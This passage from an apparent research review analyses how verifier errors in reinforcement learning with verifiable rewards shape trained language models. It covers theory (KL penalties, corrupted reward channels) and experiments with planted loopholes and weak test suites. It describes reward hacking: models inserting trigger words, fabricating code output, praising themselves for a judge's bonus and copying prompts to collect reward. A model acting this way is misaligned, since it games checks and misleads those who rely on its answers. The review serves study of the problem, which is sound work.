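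The three-part model assumes that a response with the trigger is wrong. But a word such as "Certainly" can open a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Suppose the policy chooses independently whether to include the word, with probability s, and whether to answer correctly, with probability k. The verifier accepts a response if it has the word or the right answer. Including the word then raises the chance of acceptance by 1 − k, while answering correctly raises it by 1 − s. If the log-odds of each choice grow at these rates, then

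(1/s) · ds/dt = (1/k) · dk/dt = (1 − s)(1 − k)

The ratio of s to k therefore stays constant, and learning stops when either one reaches 100%. If the policy starts with the word in 5% of its responses and the right answer in 2%, it ends up always writing the word and answering correctly 40% of the time. If it starts with the word in 5% of its responses but the right answer in 25%, it learns the task completely and ends up using the word 20% of the time.

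This is a plateau, where accuracy improves and then stops below its usual level because every response already earns full reward. Egashira and colleagues explain plateaus the same way. They expect collapse when the behavior that sets off the false positive conflicts with solving the task, as the trigger does in the three-part model. They test this distinction in training runs with deliberately planted errors.

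### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

A KL penalty also puts a price on exploits. Suppose responses with the trigger have a combined probability p at the start. If the policy moves all its probability onto them and keeps their relative frequencies, each becomes 1/p times as likely. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of this factor over the new policy's responses, is then

KL = ln(1/p)

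For a trigger that initially appears in one of every 10,000 responses, this KL divergence is 9.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It would be 6.9 nats for a trigger that appears in one of every 1,000 responses, and 3.0 nats for a word that already appears in 5% of them.

The penalty is this number multiplied by a coefficient β. With β = 0.01, switching entirely to the trigger that starts in one response out of 10,000 incurs a penalty of 0.092. This is better than making no change if it raises the acceptance rate by more than 9.2 percentage points. On a prompt that the policy almost never solves, the trigger could raise the rate by nearly 100 points. β would have to be above about 0.11 to make the full switch worse than making no change on such a prompt.

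But a KL penalty strong enough to suppress a rare exploit would also prevent the policy from learning a correct method that starts out equally rare. KL divergence measures how unusual a response was before training, regardless of whether it is right. The penalty therefore works best against strange exploits on prompts that the policy can already solve reasonably often. It does little against exploits that use common words, or on hard prompts where right answers are rarer than the exploit.

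Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each kind of response a share proportional to its starting share times exp(a/β), where a is its acceptance rate. Replicator dynamics without a penalty produce the same shares at time 1/β, so each time in the table above also corresponds to a penalty. A β of 0.05 corresponds to time 20 and keeps accuracy at 96%. At a β of about 0.019, triggers and correct answers are equally common, and at 0.01 accuracy is below 1%. In this model, a penalty has the same effect as stopping early, but the effect lasts however long training continues.

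Li and colleagues found that this protection can lower accuracy. They trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty made these errors rarer, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With β raised to 0.3, the penalty kept the errors at their original share of accepted responses, and accuracy was only 82.1%.

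A real network may be unable to represent the policy that would be best in theory. Dymetman argues that, under a weak penalty, the best policy it can represent then tends to concentrate on a few responses that the verifier accepts reliably. In one of his toy comparisons, a small enough β favors a policy whose responses are accepted 98% of the time over one whose responses are accepted 93% of the time, although the second is much closer to the starting model restricted to accepted responses. The argument applies whether or not the responses are correct, so a network that can produce a trigger more reliably than a right answer might concentrate on the trigger.

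### Corrupted reward channels

The idea that a few wrong rewards can ruin an otherwise accurate signal is older than RLVR. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, 2017) consider an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each, which in some states differs from the true reward. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In their formal model, the error is a fixed function of the state and the true reward, so it recurs each time the agent returns to that state, like a persistent verifier error.

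"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behavior. If any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which true rewards of r become 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate. The agent sees the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way, and any true reward it gains in one environment is lost in the other.

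Moya and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the training record can't, in general, reveal wrong responses that the verifier accepted, because the same verdicts produce the same distribution of records whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong.

A second theorem by Everitt and colleagues is more relevant to average error rates. It assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that high true rewards are common, and that only a limited number of states are corrupt. They construct a set of possible environments that meet these assumptions, each with at most two corrupt states. When 100 states might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes the reward it sees has a worst-case loss approaching 99% of the maximum reward per step. At most 2% of those states have a wrong reward, but the agent goes to one of them and stays. An agent that treats the rewards only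 as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly. The theorem shows that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a small loss, but because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other observations that could contradict a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues show that if the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states, it can recover the true reward under either of two conditions. It must observe the reward either from a state known to be free of corruption, or from more than 2n states of which at most n are corrupt, so that a majority vote must be right. In RLVR, an audit by a trustworthy outside checker plays a similar role. Moya and colleagues show that a correction based on audited responses can reduce accepted errors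 and increase correct answers, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier's reward.

Another of their remedies is to optimize less hard. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among states with a high observed reward instead of seeking the highest, which helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the three-part example, the equivalent would be to draw at random from the starting policy's accepted responses. About 0.55% of these contain the trigger, whereas continued training eventually raises that share to nearly 100%.

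### Why a 0/1 reward limits the damage

KL penalties can fail much more severely when rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a learned reward model's score as the sum of a response's true value and an error. Its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet their true value is no better than that model's.

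Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. One response in a thousand with a score of 1,000 adds about 1 to the average, and so does one in a million with a score of a million. If the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to make these responses that frequent shrinks toward zero as the scores become more extreme.

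With a 0/1 verifier, a trigger used in one response out of a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. An exploit can therefore bring a large gain only if the policy uses it often and incurs the corresponding KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

They also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. This result doesn't carry over to RLVR either. With a 0/1 verifier, the true value can't exceed 1, and the error depends on the true value because a false positive can occur only on a wrong response and a false negative only on a correct one.

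A policy must also diverge further from its initial model to adopt an exploit that the model rarely produces. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If "Certainly" already appeared in 5% of a model's responses, a policy could use it in every response with less than a quarter of that divergence.

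## Training runs with deliberately planted errors

The equations for competing kinds of response predict different outcomes depending on the update rule, and they leave out most of what happens inside a network. Egashira and colleagues ran experiments on language models. They started with a verifier that was always right, planted one error in it at a time, and trained models against each faulty version. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track both oracle reward and verifier reward.

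### Decimal sums with a known answer

Egashira and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates new ones on demand. The researchers tuned the difficulty so that the models would start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% with a correct verifier, which left plenty of room to see the effect of an error. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

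Some of the planted errors were random, with a false positive rate or a false negative rate of 20% or 50%. For systematic false negatives, one verifier rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. For systematic false positives, two verifiers accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the true value, 100% for one and 10% for the other. Two more accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word, "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other.

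The table shows how often each trained model was right on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, FPR 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, FNR 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
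| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

All four systematic false positives lowered scores more than any of the random errors did, in both models. Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and by 85 when the only wrong answers it accepted were those containing "python". In the near-miss runs, the size of the loophole mattered little. A tolerance of 100% accepts any answer between zero and twice the true value, yet tightening it to 10% improved final scores by only two to four points.

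Egashira and colleagues classify the effect of the random errors and the systematic false negatives as a delay, in which oracle reward lags behind the clean run but ends near it. They classify the effect of the near misses and "Certainly" as a plateau, and the effect of "python" as a collapse, in which oracle reward eventually falls.

The difference between a plateau and a collapse is even clearer when a model gets several attempts. After training with the "Certainly" verifier, Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, almost the same as the 91.0% after clean training, so it could still find the right answer but did so less reliably. After training with the "python" verifier, it solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training, so it had lost an ability it started with.

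Part of the gain in reliability doesn't require training. When Egashira and colleagues sampled from the untrained Qwen model with less randomness (a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1), its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 53.3%. With the "Certainly" verifier it reached 64.3%, only 11 points higher. The same sampling change brought untrained OLMo to 28.3%, so its plateau of 54.3% reflects more learning than Qwen's result does.

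### OLMo's loss under random rejections

One result fits poorly with the idea that random errors only delay learning. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model ended at 80.0%, 13.5 points below the clean run. It also ended 7.4 points below the run with a random FPR of 50%, although both noisy verifiers had a J of 0.5. Gupta and Joshi list this as the only random-noise run by Egashira and colleagues with a lower endpoint.

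A delay could still explain this result. In Rad and colleagues' model, an FNR above zero makes the last mistakes disappear much more slowly, so a run with false negatives can be far behind at step 500 and still eventually reach the same point. But Qwen did slightly better with a random FNR of 50% than with an FPR of 50%, so the explanation fits only one of the two language models.

The training schedule makes it harder to tell whether a run was only delayed or had reached its ceiling. Egashira and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the learning rate toward zero by the end of the run, so a slow run flattens out whether or not it has reached its ceiling. Their runs with a larger model, OLMo3-32B, lasted only 250 steps and showed wider gaps between the clean run and the delayed ones, which they attribute to the shorter training. A delay would produce this pattern, but the pattern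 doesn't show that the 7B model would have caught up.

### Two words, two habits

A model could easily add the single word "Certainly" or "python" to any response. If the policy had only done that, both runs should have plateaued, since nothing would have pushed the model to do worse arithmetic.

That is roughly what happened with "Certainly". The model opened its responses with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote Python code for the calculation and then made up the output without running the code. For the sum above, one response contained a line of code for each step and then gave −33.0534, when the correct answer is 79.637.

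When the starting model wrote "python", it also wrote code and made up the output, so training reinforced both along with the word. The verifier accepted these responses whatever their final number, so training did not reward getting the number right in them. Step-by-step arithmetic became rarer.

### Conditional advantage

To find out whether this explanation holds more generally, Egashira and colleagues defined a measure of how well the habit behind a trigger agrees with the task. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of sampled responses that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that a response y would get from a perfect verifier. The conditional advantage is the average over that set:

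C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive if responses containing it are correct more often than the others in their groups, and negative if they are correct less often. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct responses each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of +0.58. If it appears in one correct response and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is zero, because a quarter of those responses are correct, the same fraction as in the whole group.

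Egashira and colleagues measured this on 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo model, 16 for each of 576 problems. They looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the responses and found 148 made up only of letters. They used each of the 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage as the trigger in its own training run, and did the same with 22 drawn from the 119 phrases with a negative conditional advantage. This made 51 runs of up to 300 steps each.

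Initial frequency and conditional advantage together accounted for most of the outcomes. Four of the phrases illustrate the combinations:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Use the phrase while adding numbers correctly |
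| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Use the phrase while adding numbers correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solve the problem without the phrase |

"Reason step by" comes from the instruction given with every problem. The untrained model sometimes copied the instruction instead of solving the sum, and the verifier accepted these copies. By the end of training, almost all of the model's outputs were such copies.

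"Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy dropped it. The verifier rewarded either a phrase or a correct answer, so both phrases competed with correct answers. With four rollouts per problem, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups if it is equally likely on every problem, compared with 22% for one with a frequency of 5.9%. At OLMo's initial accuracy of 16%, about half of the groups would contain a correct answer. The more common phrase was therefore rewarded almost as often as correct arithmetic, while the rarer one was rewarded less often early in training and lost its advantage as the model learned to add.

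Phrases that go with correct work can spread as the model improves. "Add the first" was the rarest of the four, but it became more common because it was part of how the model solved the problems. Once it was in nearly every response, the verifier accepted everything, and oracle reward stopped rising at 0.72.

The study had only one run per phrase, and 18 runs hit a four-hour limit before step 300, some because collapsing models wrote very long responses. The phrases it calls rare appeared in around 5% of responses, so the runs don't show whether a trigger that initially appears in one response in a thousand can spread to most responses. To compute conditional advantage, a trainer also needs correct verdicts on a sample of responses and has to know which phrase to look for.

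### A stricter verifier with a worse result

A variation on the near-miss runs provides the most direct evidence against judging a verifier by its error rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, so that the verifier tolerated errors only above the true value, or only below it. The original verifier accepts every wrong answer that the one-sided verifier accepts, and others besides, so the one-sided verifier had a lower initial FPR. Neither verifier ever rejected a correct answer. Yet training went worse with the one-sided verifier, especially for OLMo, which collapsed instead of reaching a plateau.

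Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushes the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 79.637. A verifier that allows 10% error on either side accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. It doesn't reward precision within that range, but a model whose arithmetic is a little unreliable is still safest aiming at the middle, which is the correct answer. If the verifier only allows errors above the true value, it accepts anything from 79.637 to about 87.6. The correct answer is then at the bottom of the range, where the slightest underestimate loses the reward, so the safest target is about 83.6.

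### Rejecting every answer in English

Systematic false negatives can be extremely common and still do little lasting harm. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject any response that a language-detection program classified as English. Almost every correct answer was in English at first, so the false negative rate started near 100% and J started near zero. The J law predicts almost no learning at that level.

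But a few correct responses got past the rule, and only these earned any reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. The false negative rate fell quickly for both models, and accuracy then rose as it had in the other delayed runs, but later.

A policy that exploits a false positive can stop solving the problem and still get the reward. It can get around a false negative by changing the form of its answer, but the answer must still be right because the verifier rejects wrong ones. This works only if the verifier accepts some form of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues note that when a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the model has nothing to learn from there and its performance in that area plateaus.

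The two formula-code runs suggest that a planted error can hurt performance even when the model can easily avoid it. OLMo lost half a point when the verifier rejected answers with the code, but 8.9 points when it rejected answers without the code. Qwen lost less than a point in both cases.

Avoiding one verifier error can also keep a policy from exploiting another. When the verifier rejected all English responses and otherwise accepted any response containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing the English trigger, so its training was only delayed. OLMo, which kept using English words, collapsed completely.

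### Triggers that work only some of the time

In the main experiments, a trigger always earned the reward. Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that earned it only 80% or 50% of the time. "Certainly" and the near misses did less damage the less often they worked. Lowering the probability made more difference for "python". At 80%, it caused a long delay instead of a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below its usual level. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all, and the run was close to the clean one.

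Gupta and Joshi attribute this last result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from a perfect verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. That frequency affects how much reward the trigger earns compared with a correct answer.

The growth model depends on that difference. The verifier in these runs always accepted correct answers, so the ratio of triggers to correct answers should shrink when the trigger works 80% of the time, and shrink faster when it works 50% of the time. Qwen's dip and recovery at 80% also fit the temporary rise that the model predicts for weaker triggers.

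But the growth model underestimates the damage. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, replicator dynamics can't lower accuracy, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6% when the trigger always worked. Plain gradient ascent can lower accuracy, but only on problems where the trigger is already more common than the right answer. A real network shares its parameters across problems, so a habit rewarded on problems the model can't solve may spread to problems it can.

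### The same verifier with a different model

Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and the final scores varied somewhat, but the plateaus and collapses stayed the same. They found similar patterns with two other training algorithms, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and SAPO. The only exception was a near-miss run with Dr. GRPO, which held its plateau until about step 200 and then began to decline slightly. OLMo3-32B, which is more than four times as large as the model in the main runs, showed the same sequence of delays, plateaus and collapse.

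The results changed more when Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that had ruined both base models had no effect. "Certainly" led to a much lower plateau than in the base model. The researchers think this is because the instruction-tuned model gave many correct answers without the word, so the word was a poor indicator of a correct answer.

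Accepting near misses as correct made accuracy plateau in the base models but collapse in this one. Its accuracy leveled off instead of falling only when the tolerance was cut to 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could probably already get close to the right answer, so rewarding close answers taught it little. That explains the lack of progress better than it explains the decline. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the policy as well as the rate and pattern of the verifier's errors.

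Some systematic errors are also hard for any model to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried verifiers that accepted wrong answers if the response's length fell within a certain range. The FPR mostly stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near 300 tokens, about the length the model's responses reached in clean training anyway.

### Planted errors outside arithmetic

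Decimal sums are an unusually simple task, and real verifiers seldom accept an answer because of one word. Two other groups have planted errors in more complicated settings. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended instructions and health questions, with a language model as judge. In each of eight runs, they added a bonus to the judge's score when a response had one particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

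The policy exploited the bonus in six of the runs, and the timing depended on how the feature was associated with success early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses and below 1 if it is less common. The policy began exploiting features with ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 after 68 to 116 steps, but it took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features the policy never exploited were too rare in those tasks. A feature's frequency and its agreement with the task thus seem to matter here too.

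But self-praise eventually took over, while "let me verify" disappeared. A difference in the rewards could explain this. In the arithmetic runs, a correct answer already earned the maximum reward, so adding "let me verify" gained nothing. The judge added its bonus for self-praise to the quality score, so even an excellent response could still earn more by praising itself.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, question whether the damage is as unpredictable as Egashira and colleagues suggest. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. An exact verifier calculated which features of the request had mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the features a model cited were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Over 150 steps of training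 with this faulty verifier, the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another, as the model cited more and more features. With the exact verifier, quality rose to 0.838 and 0.905.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features ranked pairs wrongly about 21% of the time and scored too high. Another verifier, which randomly misread 30% of the features, ranked pairs wrongly 31% of the time but scored too low, and it did about as much harm. At the same rate of wrong rankings, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much harm as those that scored too low.

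These two measures predicted the kind of failure better than its severity. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features again did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, down from about 0.22. They could measure this weakness in advance because they had already thought of the exploit and included some explanations padded with irrelevant features when testing the verifiers.

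In all these experiments, the planted error worked the same way on every problem. But the false positives that Zhang studied in real test suites are specific to individual tasks, and an incorrect program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless on the next.

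## The view that weak tests mostly reward mistakes the model already makes

Programming tasks often come with only a few tests. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and a model writes a program that starts its running maximum at zero. The program is right for any list that contains a positive number, so it will probably pass three ordinary tests. It fails when all the numbers are negative. The model can make this mistake without any information about the tests, and rewarding the mistake may do little to change how often the model makes it.

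Zhang argues that weak tests mostly reward mistakes the model already makes. The tests accept some of the wrong programs it would write anyway, which makes the training reward too high. Alternatively, the policy could learn to exploit the tests, so that accepted mistakes become more common because they earn reward, as "python" did in Egashira and colleagues' runs. In that case, false positives should make up a growing share of the accepted programs, and the trained model should make mistakes that the untrained one didn't.

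### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang trained models on 250 tasks from MBPP, the set of basic Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. The reward came from MBPP's own tests, about three per task, in half of the runs, and from the extra tests in MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 per task, in the other half. Tasks, seeds and computing budget were the same for both. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model had five runs of 400 steps per test suite.

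Zhang counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests were false positives. This audit gave every task a leakiness score.

Zhang preregistered the main questions, writing down the analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Zhang chose or refined the other, exploratory analyses later, so any patterns they show are more likely to be due to chance.

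| Claim | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests cost less than 1.5 points on held-out tasks | Preregistered | Qwen: loss of 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 |
| The audit predicts where training rewards false positives | Preregistered | Rank correlation of 0.80 (Qwen), 0.81 (DeepSeek), 0.70 (Llama) |
| False positives concentrate on tasks the audit flagged | Preregistered | Qwen: 45.9% of rewarded programs on flagged tasks, 2.1% on others |
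| False positives grow over 800 steps | Preregistered | No growth detected (DeepSeek, Llama) |
| Many rewarded false positives are really wrong | Exploratory for Qwen | 47.57% |
| Training selects existing mistakes | Exploratory | Consistent with several checks |
| Weak tests do more harm on held-out tasks of the leaky kind | Exploratory | Qwen: loss of 1.60 points; DeepSeek: gain of 1.39 |

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, but held-out scores barely differed. Anyone who compared the two suites by training reward would have concluded that the weak tests produced a much better model.

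The small gap is less reassuring because the gains were also small. Training raised Qwen's scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a similar set of Python problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the overall gain of about two points, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. Llama's results were less precise, and its upper bound on new MBPP tasks was above 1.5 points.

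The extra tests are also imperfect and sometimes reject correct programs. The experiment therefore compares a lenient verifier with a stricter one that is also flawed, and those flaws may have cancelled some of the benefit of better tests.

An average can hide harm concentrated in some tasks. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the untrained Qwen had produced false positives, the runs with the extra tests finished 1.60 points higher, with almost no difference on the other 81. But the result for DeepSeek is in the opposite direction, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap for Qwen. Zhang also tried 106 ways of dividing the tasks. Correcting for this gave a p-value between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on the method, which is weak evidence for concentrated harm.

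### How much of the rewarded code was wrong

A correct program can fail MBPP+. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the expected answer in MBPP+ is 0 because it comes from a reference solution with a bug. The expected answers are wrong in 48 of the 102 extra tests for this task. Another task is about whole numbers, but three of its tests use decimals. A third doesn't specify whether an empty string counts as a balanced expression, but one of its tests assumes an answer.

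Two small trial checks by hand showed how much this matters. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the second, evidence overturned Zhang's label for 6 of 20 programs labeled wrong. Zhang then used written rules for individual tasks to classify all 2,821 false positives that had earned Qwen a reward. Each new rule could only remove programs from the group confirmed as wrong, so that group's share fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the rules improved.

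The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the false positives cluster in a limited number of tasks. The confirmed share is 81% when averaged by task instead of by program, because a few tasks with faulty extra tests account for many of the excused programs. The confirmed share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though the Llama audit was less thorough. Zhang had preregistered a minimum of 10% for DeepSeek.

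In Qwen's runs, about 15% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded were false positives. If just under half of those were actually wrong, about 7% of the rewarded programs had bugs. The inflation in the training reward therefore came partly from real errors and partly from programs that the stricter tests wrongly rejected.

### Mistakes that predate training

That 15% was nearly constant through Qwen's training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. If Qwen had been learning to exploit the tests, the share should have risen. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The false positives appeared early, and mostly on the tasks where the untrained model had already produced them.

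On 11 tasks, the trained models kept producing a characteristic wrong output that earned reward. Zhang then sampled new programs from the three untrained models, kept the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and checked how often they gave the same wrong output. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Other ways of combining the models give 7 or 10 tasks. In one exception, a task about filtering names by their first letter, the characteristic wrong output made up 50% of the untrained models' false positives and 94.5% of the trained models'.

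This comparison shows that most of the kinds of mistake existed before training, but not how often the model made them, because it includes only programs that were false positives.

In the largest of these recurring errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs had different code, whereas a policy that had found one reliable trick might repeat it. Zhang notes that this variety rules out fixation on one program but not learning in general. A search through the false positives of all three models found no signs of code written to trick the tests.

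Training might still have made false positives more probable by an amount too small to see in the samples. For DeepSeek and Llama, Zhang tested whether the trained model's probabilities had shifted toward false positives more than toward correct programs of similar length. Zhang found no clear shift, but the test could miss changes below 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token. A change of 0.0024 nats per token would raise the probability of a 100-token program by about 27%, so the test doesn't rule out modest reinforcement.

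### Equal rewards within a group

As in the earlier group of eight, a false positive and a correct program in the same group get the same advantage, so the rewards don't favor either one. But in some groups, every accepted program is a false positive, so only wrong programs get a positive advantage. This happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama, with false positives again defined by the extra tests.

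These groups are common on the leakiest tasks, where every program that the audit saw pass was a false positive. On those tasks, 76.8% of groups contained both accepted and rejected programs. Zhang had considered that such tasks might have little effect, because every advantage is zero if the weak tests accept all eight programs in a group. Only 14.9% of the mixed groups included a correct program that could compete with the false positives, compared with 98.8% of mixed groups on tasks where the audit found no leak.

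So the weak tests did push the policy toward wrong programs. The share of false positives among accepted programs could still stay flat, for two reasons. On the leakiest tasks, nearly all accepted programs were false positives from the start, so their share could hardly rise. On the other tasks, false positives and correct programs earn the same reward, and in Mroueh's idealized GRPO the ratio between them then stays constant while both become more common and rejected programs become rarer. The flat share is therefore good evidence that false positives didn't gain on correct programs, but weaker evidence that the reward didn't reinforce them.

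Zhang sees the lack of growth as consistent with the law of Rad and colleagues, since J is positive for these tests. But under that law, mistakes should also eventually disappear, and for Qwen and Llama they persisted. A test suite that always accepts one particular wrong program violates the law's assumption of equal leniency, and that program can persist while other mistakes disappear.

### Twice as many steps

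An exploit might need more than 400 steps to spread, so Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, three per test suite, along with the criteria for growth. The main measure, the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive, had to rise clearly over the run and be higher in the second half than in the first. A second measure had to agree.

None of these conditions held for either model. The estimated change was about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps for both, while the share of correct programs kept rising. The result is more informative for DeepSeek, where the design had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, about 3.4 points over the run. For Llama, the design would have missed a rise of about four points nearly two-thirds of the time.

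For Llama, false positives did rise as a share of all programs, by about 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps on one estimate, though another method's interval included zero. Their share of accepted programs didn't grow. This is what we would expect if training reinforces right and wrong programs alike whenever the tests accept them. Zhang's own explanation is that the rise came early, when the model was passing more of the original tests overall.

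### Fixing bugs in whole repositories

Another group, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern with a larger model and harder tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix reported problems in open-source software. They used 512 SWE-Gym tasks, after removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Three 80-step runs used the resulting tests. Three more of the same length added 493 tests across 143 of the tasks, written to reject wrong patches that had previously passed.

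On the 143 tasks, the added tests lowered the training reward by about 13 points. To see whether the policy had also changed, Zhang and colleagues applied the added tests to patches from two of the runs trained without them, and the reward fell by about as much. By this estimate, the policy trained with the added tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a policy trained without them would have. In the runs without the added tests, about 19% of the accepted patches on these tasks would have failed those tests throughout training, so wrong patches did not become more or less common among the accepted ones.

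Held-out scores didn't change detectably either. The runs with added tests scored 0.1 points lower on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. But these benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so their scores can't show whether the policy wrote fewer of them.

The added tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of accepted patches, and even the mistakes that no longer earned a reward barely declined. Since 80 steps without the reward had so little effect, we shouldn't expect rewarding these mistakes for 80 steps to increase them much. The experiment shows that these errors respond slowly to reward, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a longer run.

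There is also evidence that stronger tests help. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for software tasks on which a plausible wrong patch had earned full reward. Qwen3.5-4B then did better on held-out tasks, even though it appeared to master fewer of the training tasks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this comparison used single runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. It also covered 4,889 tasks, all with tests that were too loose, whereas Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests on about a quarter of their tasks. Replacing a larger share of the bad rewards could produce an effect that a smaller change would not.

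### Larger models and longer tasks

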